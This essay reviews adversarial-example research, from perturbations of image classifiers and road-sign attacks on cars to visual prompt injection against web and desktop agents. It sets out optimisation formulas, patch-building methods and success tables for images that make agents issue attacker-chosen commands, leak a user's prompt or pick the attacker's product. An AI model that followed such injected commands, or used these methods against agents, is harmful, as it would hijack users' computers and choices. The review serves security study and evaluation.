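Some adversarial examples are defects of a single model. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that fooled one model while ten similar models still classified the image correctly. These perturbations fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained model only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary perturbations fooled the new model 52.1% of the time. A classifier trained on relabelled images with these perturbations got 2.5% of real photographs right, compared with 23.7% for one trained with ordinary perturbations.

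The original team accepted this in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), saying they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing a model's defects would not remove the ones that do. The features may also be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some respond to small patterns linked to visible ones, while others respond to quirks of a particular dataset.

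### The alignment reading

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have reason to care about this result. A classifier trained on pictures labelled "cat" learns whatever predicts the label, which may not be what people mean by a cat. In their Distill reply, Ilyas and his co-authors described the focus of their work as "human-alignment" and said that models have to learn the right features. The worry is that a more capable system could learn a similar stand-in for human wishes and still behave well in every ordinary test. Carlini drew the same parallel in 2024, saying that language models look aligned on ordinary questions but can still give a dangerous answer when a request is reworded.

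However, misclassifying a perturbed photograph is very different from misunderstanding a goal. An attacker chooses a perturbation to cause an error, whereas a system with a badly learned goal would go wrong through its own choices. It is also debatable whether the classifier has the wrong concept. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) considers whether people miss the patterns a classifier uses because of limited eyesight or understanding, in which case the model may have found something real. Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued in the Distill discussion that models rely on superficial correlations, and that invisible features are a special case of this broader problem. If they are right, small perturbations may not be the best way to study it.

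### Carlini's question about real attacks

None of these reasons shows that anyone is in danger. In his 2021 talk, Carlini asked, "Do we have real attacks yet?" He scored attacks on whether they involved new ideas, targeted a real system, and had a realistic threat model. Only attacks on ad blockers met all three criteria.

That case did well because a website that wants its advertisements to get past a visual ad blocker still needs people to read them, so it has a reason to keep their appearance much the same. The website also supplies the page that the blocker processes. An attacker who places a picture in front of a web agent is in much the same position.

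Carlini then named content filters and malware detectors as worthwhile targets. Someone attacking a content filter may be able to submit only a limited number of inputs, without knowing the network's design or how the system preprocesses images. For malware, he noted, limits on the size of a perturbation don't matter. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022), he still asked, "Who even is the adversary here?", and called for more attacks and defences on practical systems. According to its summary, a later lecture, *Making Adversarial ML Practical*, would cover four practical attacks, including adversarial examples that transfer to ChatGPT.

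### Preparation or diversion?

By then much of the field had moved on to language models. Rando and colleagues, who include Carlini, argue that this shift made the research harder to do well. The version of their paper published at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, is titled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress".

Some researchers argue that attacks on language models are harder to study than small image perturbations, partly because there is no natural limit on the prompt, as there was on how much an attacker could change each pixel. Dangerous instructions are dangerous whatever prompt produced them. A wrong image label is also easier to recognise than a harmful answer, so researchers often ask another language model to judge the answers, and that model can be wrong or fooled too. Text comes in separate units that can't be changed slightly like pixel values,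 so gradients are a poor guide, and people who write attacks by hand still beat automated searches. Companies also change their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

Rando and colleagues consider the reply that research was bound to get harder once the field finally moved from toy problems to real security. They accept that showing a real vulnerability is valuable even when the harm is hard to measure. For scientific understanding, they still recommend narrow, well-defined problems like the pixel budget. They want each paper to state which of these two purposes it serves, a distinction close to Olsson's.

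Multimodal agents restore some advantages that researchers lost with language models. An agent that reads screenshots takes pixels as input, so an attacker with its weights can use gradients again. Researchers can also check whether the agent clicked the wrong button without asking anyone to judge harm. The earlier research therefore prepared people for agents in two ways. Its attack methods carry over well, and so does the experience of testing defences properly, which Carlini in 2022 considered the field's clearest gain.

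Research on small perturbations did much less for people who have to defend models. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* found that adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, was ineffective against images that a generator made from scratch. Visual prompt injection is also not bound by any limit on pixel changes. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had recommended borrowing established practices from computer systems security, and those practices do not depend on the size of a perturbation.

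So the charge of diversion seems fair for the defence work and weaker for the attacks and tests. But even the number of papers on attacks and tests is hard to justify by what work on agents later needed. Researchers had published gradient search within a budget and transfer between models by 2017, when Carlini's list of papers would have been a small fraction of its later length.

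## How a perturbed image makes an agent issue a command

These attacks use much the same gradient search as in 2017, but they now target models that write text. An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so an attacker can only replace one label with another. A vision-language model takes in an image and text and writes a reply. If an agent's software carries out what the model writes, an attacker who controls the reply also controls the agent's actions.

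### From a wrong label to a chosen sequence of words

A vision-language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model gives every token a probability of coming next, the software picks one, and the model takes the text so far as input for the next step. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, write the probability of a whole output as a product:

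P(w₁, …, w_L | x, u) = P(w₁ | x, u) × P(w₂ | x, u, w₁) × … × P(w_L | x, u, w₁, …, w_{L−1}).

Here x is the image, u is the text that comes with it, and w₁ to w_L are the tokens of the output. In a command attack, the attacker fixes these tokens in advance and looks for the perturbation that makes them most probable:

maximise P(w₁, …, w_L | x + δ, u) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The attack works like older attacks on image classifiers, except that the target is a sentence instead of a label. To find the perturbation, the attacker feeds the model the earlier target tokens as if it had already written them, then changes the image to make the next target token more likely.

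Because the token probabilities multiply, each one has to be very high. If the command has 33 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90%, the whole command has a probability of only about 3%. At 99% per token, it has a probability of about 72%.

Success also depends on how the software picks tokens. Deterministic decoding always picks the most probable token, so the attack works as long as each target token ranks first at its step, even if some have a probability of only 51%. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so one wrong token can spoil the command.

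Wang and colleagues found it harder to make a model produce an exact output than to attack a classifier. Standard projected gradient descent failed to do this on LLaVA, an open vision-language model. They blamed the long chain of probabilities and the abrupt corrections the method makes when a pixel value exceeds the budget. With a smoother search, they got four open models to write a chosen sentence in 78–100% of attempts, depending on the model and the prompt. Other groups have succeeded with projected gradient descent, so the difficulty seems to depend on the details of the search.

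The agent's parser then has to recognise the model's output as a command. In *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023) considered assistants whose software runs any text formatted as a tool call, such as a request to send an email, and hides that text from the user.

Fu and colleagues' perturbed images made an open model write such calls about 98% of the time, in formats taken from real products. The search also rewarded a normal answer to the user's question, so that the conversation would look ordinary. The success rate is somewhat inflated because they reported the best of three runs with different random seeds, and some runs failed completely while others were almost perfect. They reasoned that an attacker would also keep the best image, which seems fair if the attacker can test images in advance.

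### Why one image can specify a whole command

Faint changes to a picture can determine dozens of words, and an image has far more room than the information in those words requires. Choosing one of 1,000 labels takes about 10 bits of information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,256, the size that recent Llama models use, takes about 17 bits, so a command of 52 tokens takes about 880. An image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels holds three million colour values, and the attacker can move each of them up or down.

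The model also has to respond to those changes. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how strongly language models do so. A language model turns each input token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Fort altered these numbers directly and searched for values that would force the model to write a random sequence of tokens. The longest sequence that worked at least half the time followed a simple rule:

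t_max = κ × a,

where a is the number of input tokens whose activations the attacker controls. The multiplier κ ranged from about 24 to 128 across the eight models tested. In other words, control over one input token's activations was enough to dictate dozens of output tokens.

Attackers who could only swap words did much worse than those who could change a model's activations directly. In the smallest model of one family, they needed about eight input tokens to determine a single output token. Activations, unlike words, can take almost any value. Many vision-language models convert an image directly into activations and insert them among those of the text, so changing an image gives an attacker something closer to direct access to the activations.

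Fort also checked whether distance weakens the effect, which matters for agents because they work with long prompts. In the same small model, one token's activations still determined about eight output tokens when 2,000 tokens of random text separated them.

Across the eight models, an attacker had to control between 15 and 49 bits of input for each bit of output. At the highest of these rates, a 52-token command would take about 43,000 bits, which is little compared with three million colour values. But this comparison makes the attack look easier than it is, because Fort could set activations freely, while someone who perturbs an image can only make small changes to pixel values, which then pass through an image encoder. Fort's largest model was also small by current standards, with 2.8 billion parameters.

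Research on text compression supports the same conclusion. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) calculated that a vector of 2,048 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, could in theory hold about 1,931 tokens. Its experiments came fairly close to that, as its title suggests. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a follow-up, associates this compression with a loss of the model's other capabilities. The model may therefore reproduce the crammed text without using it as it uses ordinary words.

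### Image hijacks

The idea of controlling a model's text output with an image dates from 2023. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* demonstrated it on two open models that July. According to Fu and colleagues, its images worked only with the prompt they were built for, but an attacker who posts a picture online can't know what a user will ask.

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, dealt with this by optimising one image over many prompts at once:

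minimise the sum, over all prompts u, of L(M(x, u), B(u)).

M is the model, and B(u) is the reply the attacker wants M to give to prompt u. The loss L is small when the model gives that reply a high probability. Bailey and colleagues used 52,000 ordinary instructions as prompts, then tested the finished images on 1,000 instructions left out of the search.

The researchers had in mind a personal assistant that browses the web, handles private email and acts by writing calls to other software. Instead of building one, they gave images directly to a version of LLaVA and checked the text it wrote.

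Two of the attacks are close to what an agent would face. In one, the image had to make the model write a fixed sentence directing the user to a malicious website. In the other, it had to make the model write a call that would email the user's prompt to the attacker. The second is harder because the output must include an exact copy of the prompt, which the attacker has never seen.

| What the attacker could change | Fixed sentence | Call that leaks the user's prompt |
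|---|---|---|
| Every pixel value, by up to 2/255 | 0% | 0% |
| Every pixel value, by up to 4/255 | 94% | 80% |
| Every pixel value, by up to 8/255 | 99% | 73% |
| Every pixel value, by up to 16/255 | 99% | 90% |
| Every pixel value, by up to 32/255 | 100% | 96% |
| A patch in a fixed place, 7% of the image | 95% | 4% |
| A patch in a fixed place, 20% of the image | 100% | 92% |
| A patch in a random place, 51% of the image | 98% | 0% |
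| Extra text only, no image | 13.5% | 0% |

Success rises sharply between 2/255 and 4/255, a difference of two steps on a scale of 256. Patches whose position varied had to be much larger than patches in a fixed place. Most of the text attack's outputs contained the malicious sentence but failed the exact-match requirement because extra words followed it, so the measured success rate understates how well the attack worked. A user might still have followed the link, though a program that expects a precise format would probably have rejected the output.

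Bailey and colleagues also tried to make an image work like a written instruction to answer as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. With no limit on the perturbation, 85% of the model's answers fitted the false claim, but with a limit of 16/255 only 10% did. They also tried to bring the model's internal representation of an image close to that of a written prompt, but this didn't work either.

The perturbation makes a particular output more probable, and the experiments suggest that this is much easier than conveying an instruction. Scientific American's *The New Frontier of AI Hacking* is therefore misleading when it describes images implanted with "messages invisible to the human eye", since the attacker doesn't hide text for the model to read and obey.

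### From a model to a working agent

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) extends the attack from a model to an agent that operates a Windows computer. The attack uses a "malicious image patch", a perturbed region of the screen that makes the agent write a harmful command when it takes a screenshot.

An agent's software makes the attack harder by altering the picture and adding text before the model receives it. It first passes the screenshot to a screen parser, a program that finds the buttons, icons and text, draws numbered boxes around them and describes each one in words. It then resizes the marked-up screenshot and gives it to the model with the user's request, general instructions, notes from earlier steps and the parser's descriptions. This text came to about 4,000 tokens for a desktop and 5,200 for a social media page.

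In simplified form, the attacker's problem is to

minimise L(M(u, R(S + δ)), w).

S is the marked-up screenshot, R is the resizing step, u is all the text and w is the target command. Four features of the agent restrict the perturbation δ or complicate the search for it.

The attacker controls only part of the screen. Aichberger and colleagues tested one patch in the middle of a desktop background, covering about a seventh of the screen, and a slightly smaller one in the picture of a social media post. They could not change anything outside the patch, so the patch had to outweigh the rest of the screen and thousands of tokens of ordinary text.

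The patch also had to consist of whole-number colour values, whereas a gradient search produces fractional changes. An attack that depended on a change of 3.4 might fail once a computer rounded it to 3. Aichberger and colleagues therefore rounded the patch after every step of the search, so that they were optimising a patch a screen could show.

The parser was a bigger obstacle because it isn't differentiable. A gradient search has to trace how a tiny change in a pixel affects the final output, but a parser either draws a box or doesn't. The researchers avoided the problem by running the parser first and then optimising the patch on the screenshot with the boxes already drawn. This works only if no box overlaps the patch, since the attacker can't alter the pixels of a drawn box. The perturbation also mustn't change which boxes the parser draws. They met the first condition by choosing the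 patch's position or its underlying picture. They checked the second throughout the search and were ready to return to an earlier version of the patch if the boxes changed, but never had to.

Resizing caused a similar difficulty. The attacker sets pixels in the full screenshot, but the model receives a resized version, and the resizing method may not be differentiable either. During the search, Aichberger and colleagues replaced that method with a close, differentiable approximation so they could calculate how each original pixel affected the model's output.

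The attack could change any pixel value by at most 25/255. On the desktop, the perturbation also faded towards the corners of the patch, which lowered the average limit to about 3/255.

### One screen, many screens and other models

Aichberger and colleagues tested two target commands. One, 33 tokens long, was meant to exhaust the computer's memory, and the other, 52 tokens long, opened a pornographic website. Each patch contained the complete command because the researchers had found that agents steered more indirectly often failed to work out the harmful steps themselves.

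They ran their tests in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft environment for training and evaluating agents. They used 12 tasks and 12 screenshots per setting to build patches and kept another 12 of each for testing. The main model was an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision, whose weights Meta had released. An attempt counted as a success only if the model's output matched the target exactly. The table gives ranges across the commands and settings tested, except for the patch built on three models, where the range is across models.

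| Patch and test | Deterministic decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Built for one prompt and screen, tested on the same pair | 100% | 100% |
| Same patches, new prompts on the same screen | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| Same patches, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| Built for many prompts and screens, tested on new pairs | 100% | 75–90% |
| Same patches, new pairs and a different screen parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
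| Same patches, reached partway through a task, new screens | 42–67% | 38–45% |
| Built for three models, tested on those models with new pairs | 100% | 93–96% |
| Same patch, a fourth model | 0% | 0% |

A patch built for one screen failed on every other screen, even though the new screens differed only in details such as the position of desktop icons or the other posts in a feed. Changing the prompt reduced the patch's success much less. The search had probably fitted the patch to one exact arrangement of pixels and boxes, which a new prompt doesn't change.

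Building a patch for many prompts and screens largely solved this problem, but the search took 20,000 to 28,000 steps instead of 600 to 3,000. With deterministic decoding, the resulting patches succeeded on every new combination of prompt and screen, except with the different parser. Success rates were lower with sampling, as expected when the probabilities of all the tokens in a command are multiplied together. Even the 75% rate for the 33-token command implies an average probability of about 99.1% per token.

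These new screens were still fairly similar to the old ones, and the layouts of real pages vary more. Icons never covered the patch, and the post containing it always came first in the feed.

The test with a different parser is more demanding because a new parser changes both the boxes on the screenshot and the descriptions in the prompt. One patch for the website command still worked 98% of the time on new pairs with deterministic decoding. The other three patches fell to between 40% and 62%, so an attacker would benefit from knowing which parser the agent uses or including several parsers in the search.

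Agents have usually done some work before they come across a picture. To imitate this, Aichberger and colleagues asked the agent to summarise the latest content on a social media site, starting from an empty desktop. The agent took between one and ten steps to reach the site. They then inserted the patch into screenshots of the site and kept the agent's accumulated notes in the prompt. The attack's success rate on new screens fell to between 38% and 67%. The patches evidently still depended partly on the text around them, although these rates would still be high for an attack on a real user.

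The final experiment used one patch for three models: the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 Vision with 11 and 90 billion parameters, and the base version of the smaller model. Instruction tuning is extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. After about 74,000 steps, the patch worked on all three. It failed every time on the base version of the larger model, though it slightly raised the probability of the target command.

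That failure is striking because the fourth model was so close to the others. The patch worked on the instruction-tuned version of that model and on a smaller base model from the same family. Bailey and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2023. Their image, built for two models, succeeded in 99.8% and 80.6% of attempts on those models and never on a third. In both studies, adding models to the search made the attack work on those models, but not on one that was left out. Closed models are therefore much harder to attack, because an attacker can't obtain the weights needed to include them in the search.

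### What the attacker needed

The high success rates depend on white-box access. Aichberger and colleagues had the weights of every model they attacked successfully, and they knew the agent's command format. An attacker could get both without much difficulty if the agent were built from openly available parts. They used a single machine with eight data-centre processors, which is expensive, but a determined group could rent one.

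They also measured what the model wrote rather than what happened to the computer. In principle, the agent's software runs any correctly formatted command, so an exact match should lead to the action, but much can go wrong in between. When Liu and colleagues attacked newer open models with the same kind of objective, the models produced the target text in 84.5% of cases, but the intended effect occurred in only 20.3%.

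Aichberger and colleagues describe a possible worm, a patch that would make an agent share the picture containing it on social media, where other agents would see it and share it again. They left a systematic study of this to future work, and neither of the two commands they tested involved sharing anything. Scientific American wrote in 2025 that there were no known reports of malicious image patches outside experiments.

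Aichberger and colleagues argue that the attack could matter even if it rarely works. If hundreds of millions of people used such agents, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. The arithmetic is right, but in their results the chance of success depends on the model rather than being small and even everywhere. A patch works most of the time on the models it was built for and, in the one case they tested, never on another. The number of victims would therefore depend on how many people run agents on exactly those models and come across the picture. An attacker would gain most by targeting a widely used open model that developers leave unchanged. The failure on the fourth model is a hint that further training might protect an agent by accident, but they didn't test that.

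## Whether perturbations survive cameras, roads and web pages

In July 2017, Lu and colleagues tested whether perturbed stop signs still work when photographed from different positions. They cropped the signs out of 100 photographs and made three altered copies of each, using three attacks on YOLO, a popular object detector. A detector finds objects in a whole scene, whereas a classifier only labels a picture. They used a perturbation budget of 51/255, much larger than usual, to rule out weak attacks as the reason for any failure. Then they printed the signs on ordinary paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, to imitate full-sized signs a few metres from a car.

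From 0.5 metres, the detector found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by the most effective attack. From 1.5 metres, the figures were 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect. Lu and colleagues explained that a camera can't pick up the fine patterns in these perturbations from further away. They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in all the others. A car that took a majority vote over recent frames would have ignored the mistake.

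The paper's evidence was weaker than the "NO need to worry" in its title suggests. The detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, which left little room for an attack to make things worse. Distance also didn't always weaken an attack. One attack on a classifier used coarser patterns, and with it the recognition rate for altered signs fell from 70% of the normal rate at 0.5 metres to 23% at 1.5 metres. In Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, Ian Goodfellow said that the altered signs "do clearly interfere" with the detector. Nicolas Papernot, his frequent co-author, added that a more sophisticated attacker would design the pattern to work from several angles. Lu and colleagues had themselves asked whether anyone could do this.

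### Optimising over many views at once

Athalye (2017) replied within about a week in *Robust adversarial inputs*, published by OpenAI. He agreed that ordinary perturbations are fragile. He had altered a photograph of a cat so that a classifier called it a desktop computer, and enlarging the picture by just 0.2% restored the correct label. But when he randomly rescaled the picture throughout the search for a perturbation, he found one that worked at every scale he wanted. When he added random rotations, shifts and noise to the search, the resulting perturbation withstood those too.

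Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called the method expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that will

maximise the average over t of [log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))].

Here x is the original image and y* is the label the attacker wants. Each t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change in brightness, so t(x′) is the picture that reaches the classifier. The first term rewards a high probability for the chosen label. The second penalises visible differences d between the altered and original pictures, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. At each step of the search, the attacker draws a few random transformations and follows the gradient averaged over them.

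Suppose one perturbation gives the chosen label a probability of 99% at one distance and 0.1% at two others, while a second perturbation gives it 60% at all three. The average log-probability is about −4.6 for the first and −0.5 for the second. The search therefore selects the second, although the first is much better at one distance.

The same formula works for solid objects if x is the colour pattern on the object's surface and t renders the object in a random position. For each position, every pixel in the image is a weighted sum of points in the pattern plus a constant, so the attacker can calculate how a change to the pattern affects each view.

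Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs to make a classifier give each one a randomly chosen label, and it did so in 96.4% of random views. They also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times. A standard classifier called the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs and recognised it in 2%. It called the baseball an espresso in 59% and recognised it in 10%.

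A perturbation generally has to be larger to work across a wider range of views. By the researchers' measure of visible difference, the average change was about a hundred times as large for solid objects as for flat pictures. Lu and colleagues were wrong that changing viewpoints would defeat these attacks, but the attacks that survive are less like the imperceptible changes that the defence papers studied.

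### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, deliberately used visible changes because cameras can't register very faint ones and printers can't reproduce every colour. They designed black and white stickers to look like the graffiti people are used to ignoring. Their search also averaged over many views, but it used real photographs of signs as well as simulated distortions. They confined the changes to sticker-shaped areas and penalised colours that would print badly.

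Researchers tested a stickered stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. The classifier labeled it a 45 mph speed limit sign every time. When they filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph, the classifier made the same mistake in 84.8% of the sampled frames. They had trained this classifier themselves and used its weights to design the stickers. They had also cropped each frame closely around the sign by hand, which a real car could not rely on. With looser, partly random crops, the classifier made the intended mistake about 70% of the time.

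In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues criticized that cropping in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two standard detectors on the same pictures and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. A detector has to draw its own box around a sign and rarely draws it exactly, so the pattern can appear at many positions and sizes within the box. Close cropping by hand removes most of this variation. Lu and colleagues said there was no evidence of a physical object that could fool a detector, but they did not claim that detectors were immune.

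That was true for about two months. In December, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) described an attack that fooled the same two detectors and also worked on physical objects, though it needed large perturbations. By then, Eykholt and colleagues had extended their stickers to YOLO. The failures of 2017 had come from attacks designed for one view or for the wrong kind of model, so they were weak evidence of what an attacker could do after correcting the design.

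### From a fooled detector to a car that fails to stop

A car can still behave correctly when its detector makes mistakes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how often four detectors found attacked stop signs at each distance on a real road. They fed these rates into a simulated car that also tracked objects, planned its route and controlled its speed. They tested published attacks at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The car never drove past the stop line, even though the most effective attack had made the detector miss the sign 71.2% of the time on average.

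That average overstates how well the attack worked. It covers nine distance ranges out to 45 metres, and beyond 20 metres this detector also missed the unaltered sign. A sign with no stickers, scored the same way, would have a "success rate" of about 66%.

The attacks also failed at the distances that mattered for braking. At 30 mph the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. Under one attack, a detector still found the sign 90.4% of the time at 15 to 20 metres, so the car was already tracking the sign before it had to brake. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the distances at which a car has to see the sign, the rate of violations rose by around 70%. As in 2017, attacks that had failed became much more effective once they took into account a part of the system they had ignored.

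### Tests on production cars

The same research group later tested real cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. The earlier studies they reviewed had each tested at most one. They chose three published attacks meant to hide a sign from the car, all of which had transferred between research models in physical tests. They rebuilt the attacks because none of the original code was public, and designed each one on two openly available detectors because the cars' own recognition models were secret.

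The researchers placed stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park, drove past each one three times at 5 mph, and watched the dashboard to see whether the car had registered it. Not every car recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model. In these combinations, the cars registered every unaltered sign. The attack failed all three times in 28 combinations and worked all three times in the other two, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers.

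Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. One came from an attack with a reported transfer rate of 18.9%. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its designers had also reported success on a commercial car. Results on research models evidently did not reliably predict which attacks would work on the road.

Wang and colleagues found that part of the explanation may lie in how cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still displayed it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could register it. To fake a sign, it has to work only once. If f₁ to f_m are the chances that an attack works in each of m such intervals, then

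chance of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m,

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_m).

With five intervals and a 50% chance of success in each, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and faking about 97%. The usual measure, which averages over all frames, would give 50% for both. The formulas treat the intervals as independent, which is a simplification. When Wang and colleagues rescored the three hiding attacks this way, using the detectors the attacks were designed for, their success rates fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2%.

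But memory can't fully explain the results. One of the four cars had no such memory, yet every attack on it failed, while the car that was fooled twice did have one. The attackers' lack of access to the cars' models probably mattered too. The low speed also made the attacks harder, because the cars had far more time to register the sign than they would have on a road. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph and just over 2 seconds at 30 mph.

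Later work fits the prediction that fake signs are easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues used an image generator to make posters that cars, but not most people, mistake for traffic signs. They designed the posters on an open detector and tested them on two production cars, with ten drives in each scenario. In 97% of the drives, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing. The goal, method and conditions differed from the earlier test, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the cars' memory.

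The posters are easy to see. When Ma and colleagues showed pictures to 121 people, few (21%) thought their picture contained a real sign, but fewer than half (41%) thought they were likely to see such an image in daily life. The posters are also not perturbations, since there was no original picture to alter. The sceptics' premise therefore holds fairly well for faint changes seen through a camera, but not for adversarial examples in the broad sense.

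### What changes on a screen

The colour values in an image can reach a web agent almost exactly, because a screenshot involves no printer, lens or weather. This removes the physical obstacles that led Eykholt and colleagues to use visible stickers. But a shop may reorder its products, show different ones on the next visit or resize their pictures, and the agent's software may resize the whole screenshot again. Aichberger and colleagues found that a patch built for one exact screen failed on all others.

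Reordering also changes what the attacker needs the model to write, because many agents choose an item by its number or label. If the attacker's product is item 3 on one visit and item 7 on the next, an image that makes the model write "click 3" will lead the agent to select somebody else's product on the second visit.

Han and colleagues designed an attack called WebMirage to deal with this. The attacker prepares an image, such as a product picture or a profile photograph, with access to the weights of the agent's model and the code of its software. Once the image is on the page, the attacker can't change anything else, including the page's code, the user's request and the other listings.

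They first identify the places on a page where the image could appear, which are those that hold the same kind of content at a similar size. They then build many versions of the page with the image in different places and different pictures around it. For each version, they also rebuild the list of items that the agent's software would give the model. In simplified form, the attacker has to

minimise the average over k and z of L(M(I(δ, k, z), q_k), y_k), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255.

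Here k is the place where the image appears, z is the set of pictures around it, and I is the resulting screenshot. The text q_k contains the user's request and the rebuilt list of items, and y_k is the command that selects the attacker's item in that list. As before, M is the model, δ is the perturbation, and L is small when the model gives the desired command a high probability.

This is expectation over transformation with page layouts in place of camera angles. Athalye and colleagues wanted the same label from every view, but here the right command changes with the page. The perturbation therefore has to make the model output whichever command is right for the altered picture.

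Han and colleagues also traced which words in the model's reply the parser keeps, such as the item's label and the action. Targeting only those words cut the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5. Average success rose from 70.4% to 91.9%, as one would expect, since small chances of error add up quickly over a long output.

### How WebMirage performed

The tests covered 1,710 tasks on 13 public websites, including Amazon and Airbnb, and 540 tasks in a simulated shop. Han and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent, without the attack, completed and in which it chose an item other than the attacker's. They counted an attack as successful only if the browser clicked on the attacker's item, and they scored three earlier attacks the same way after adapting them to this task. SeeAct and WebVoyager are web agents, and VisualWebArena is a test environment where they ran an agent with two ways of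 listing the items on a page.

| Agent | Instructions hidden in page text | Image that steers the model's description or reasoning | Image that calls for one fixed command | WebMirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 6.2% | 14.5% | 16.7% | 90.0% |
| WebVoyager | 5.0% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 85.4% |
| VisualWebArena, items listed as text | 9.6% | 8.9% | 18.4% | 96.2% |
| VisualWebArena, items marked on the screenshot | 4.8% | 9.3% | 16.6% | 95.8% |
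| Average | 6.4% | 12.1% | 17.4% | 91.9% |

These rates are for page arrangements that Han and colleagues used to build the perturbation, but with new user requests. On new arrangements, WebMirage's success rate against SeeAct fell by 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of website. The earlier image attacks did much worse on new arrangements, with success rates of at most 5.5% and 12.5%.

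A more controlled test used shopping pages with four suitable products. When only the three other pictures changed, the attack's success rate fell from 97.4% with one new picture to 91.4% with three. Moving only the attacker's image lowered it from 96.8% to 85.6%. When both varied, it was 80.0%. These changes weakened the attack far less than an extra metre of distance weakened the best attack of Lu and colleagues in 2017. The test was still easier than the open web, because the parts of the page outside the listings did not change.

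The size of the image made a bigger difference. Success averaged 97.4% when the image filled 10% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 62.8% at 2%. This may partly explain why the results were weakest on a site for finding carers and other home help, where the profile pictures are small. A larger perturbation budget also raised the success rate on shopping sites, from 73.2% at 8/255 to 93.8% at 16/255.

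### What the rescoring says about earlier rates

The gap between 17.4% and 91.9% suggests that earlier studies did not measure control of an agent. Han and colleagues argue that the earlier image attacks targeted what the model wrote but did not account for what the browser did next. A model can describe the attacker's product as the best match and still choose another one, or write a command that selects the wrong item. Liu and colleagues had similarly found that a single attack often produced the target text without the intended effect.

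These results do not show, though, that the earlier published rates were several times too high. Wang and colleagues rescored the sign attacks using the same measurements and a different formula, so their rates fell entirely because of the new criterion. Han and colleagues also changed the task. The text attack was originally used to extract private information through web forms. The strongest image attack was designed to make agents open a fixed web address, a command that stays the same however a page is arranged. It was not designed to make them click on a numbered item, as the new test required.

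Even so, the numbering can't be the main reason for the attack's low score, because the attack also did badly on the arrangements used to build it. Han and colleagues attribute the score to the difficulty of forcing the model to produce a whole reply word for word. But their own attack still averaged 70.4% when it targeted the whole reply, so other differences between the two attacks must matter too.

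The low scores are also a poor guide to how well the agents would resist a better attack. WebMirage succeeded most of the time against the same models with the same perturbation budget. For the agents, as for the simulated cars, a low success rate is evidence of security only if the attack was designed for the whole system.

WebMirage did not test whether the altered image still works after being uploaded to a website. To avoid exposing real customers to the attack, Han and colleagues replaced the image inside their own browser. Many sites shrink and recompress the pictures that users upload. Compression alone lowered the attack's success rate to 75.2% in their tests, and they did not report results for an attacker who allowed for compression in advance. The models were also fairly old and openly available, and the agents all chose from a list of items rather than clicking on screen coordinates.

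## Whether attackers can do it without the model's weights

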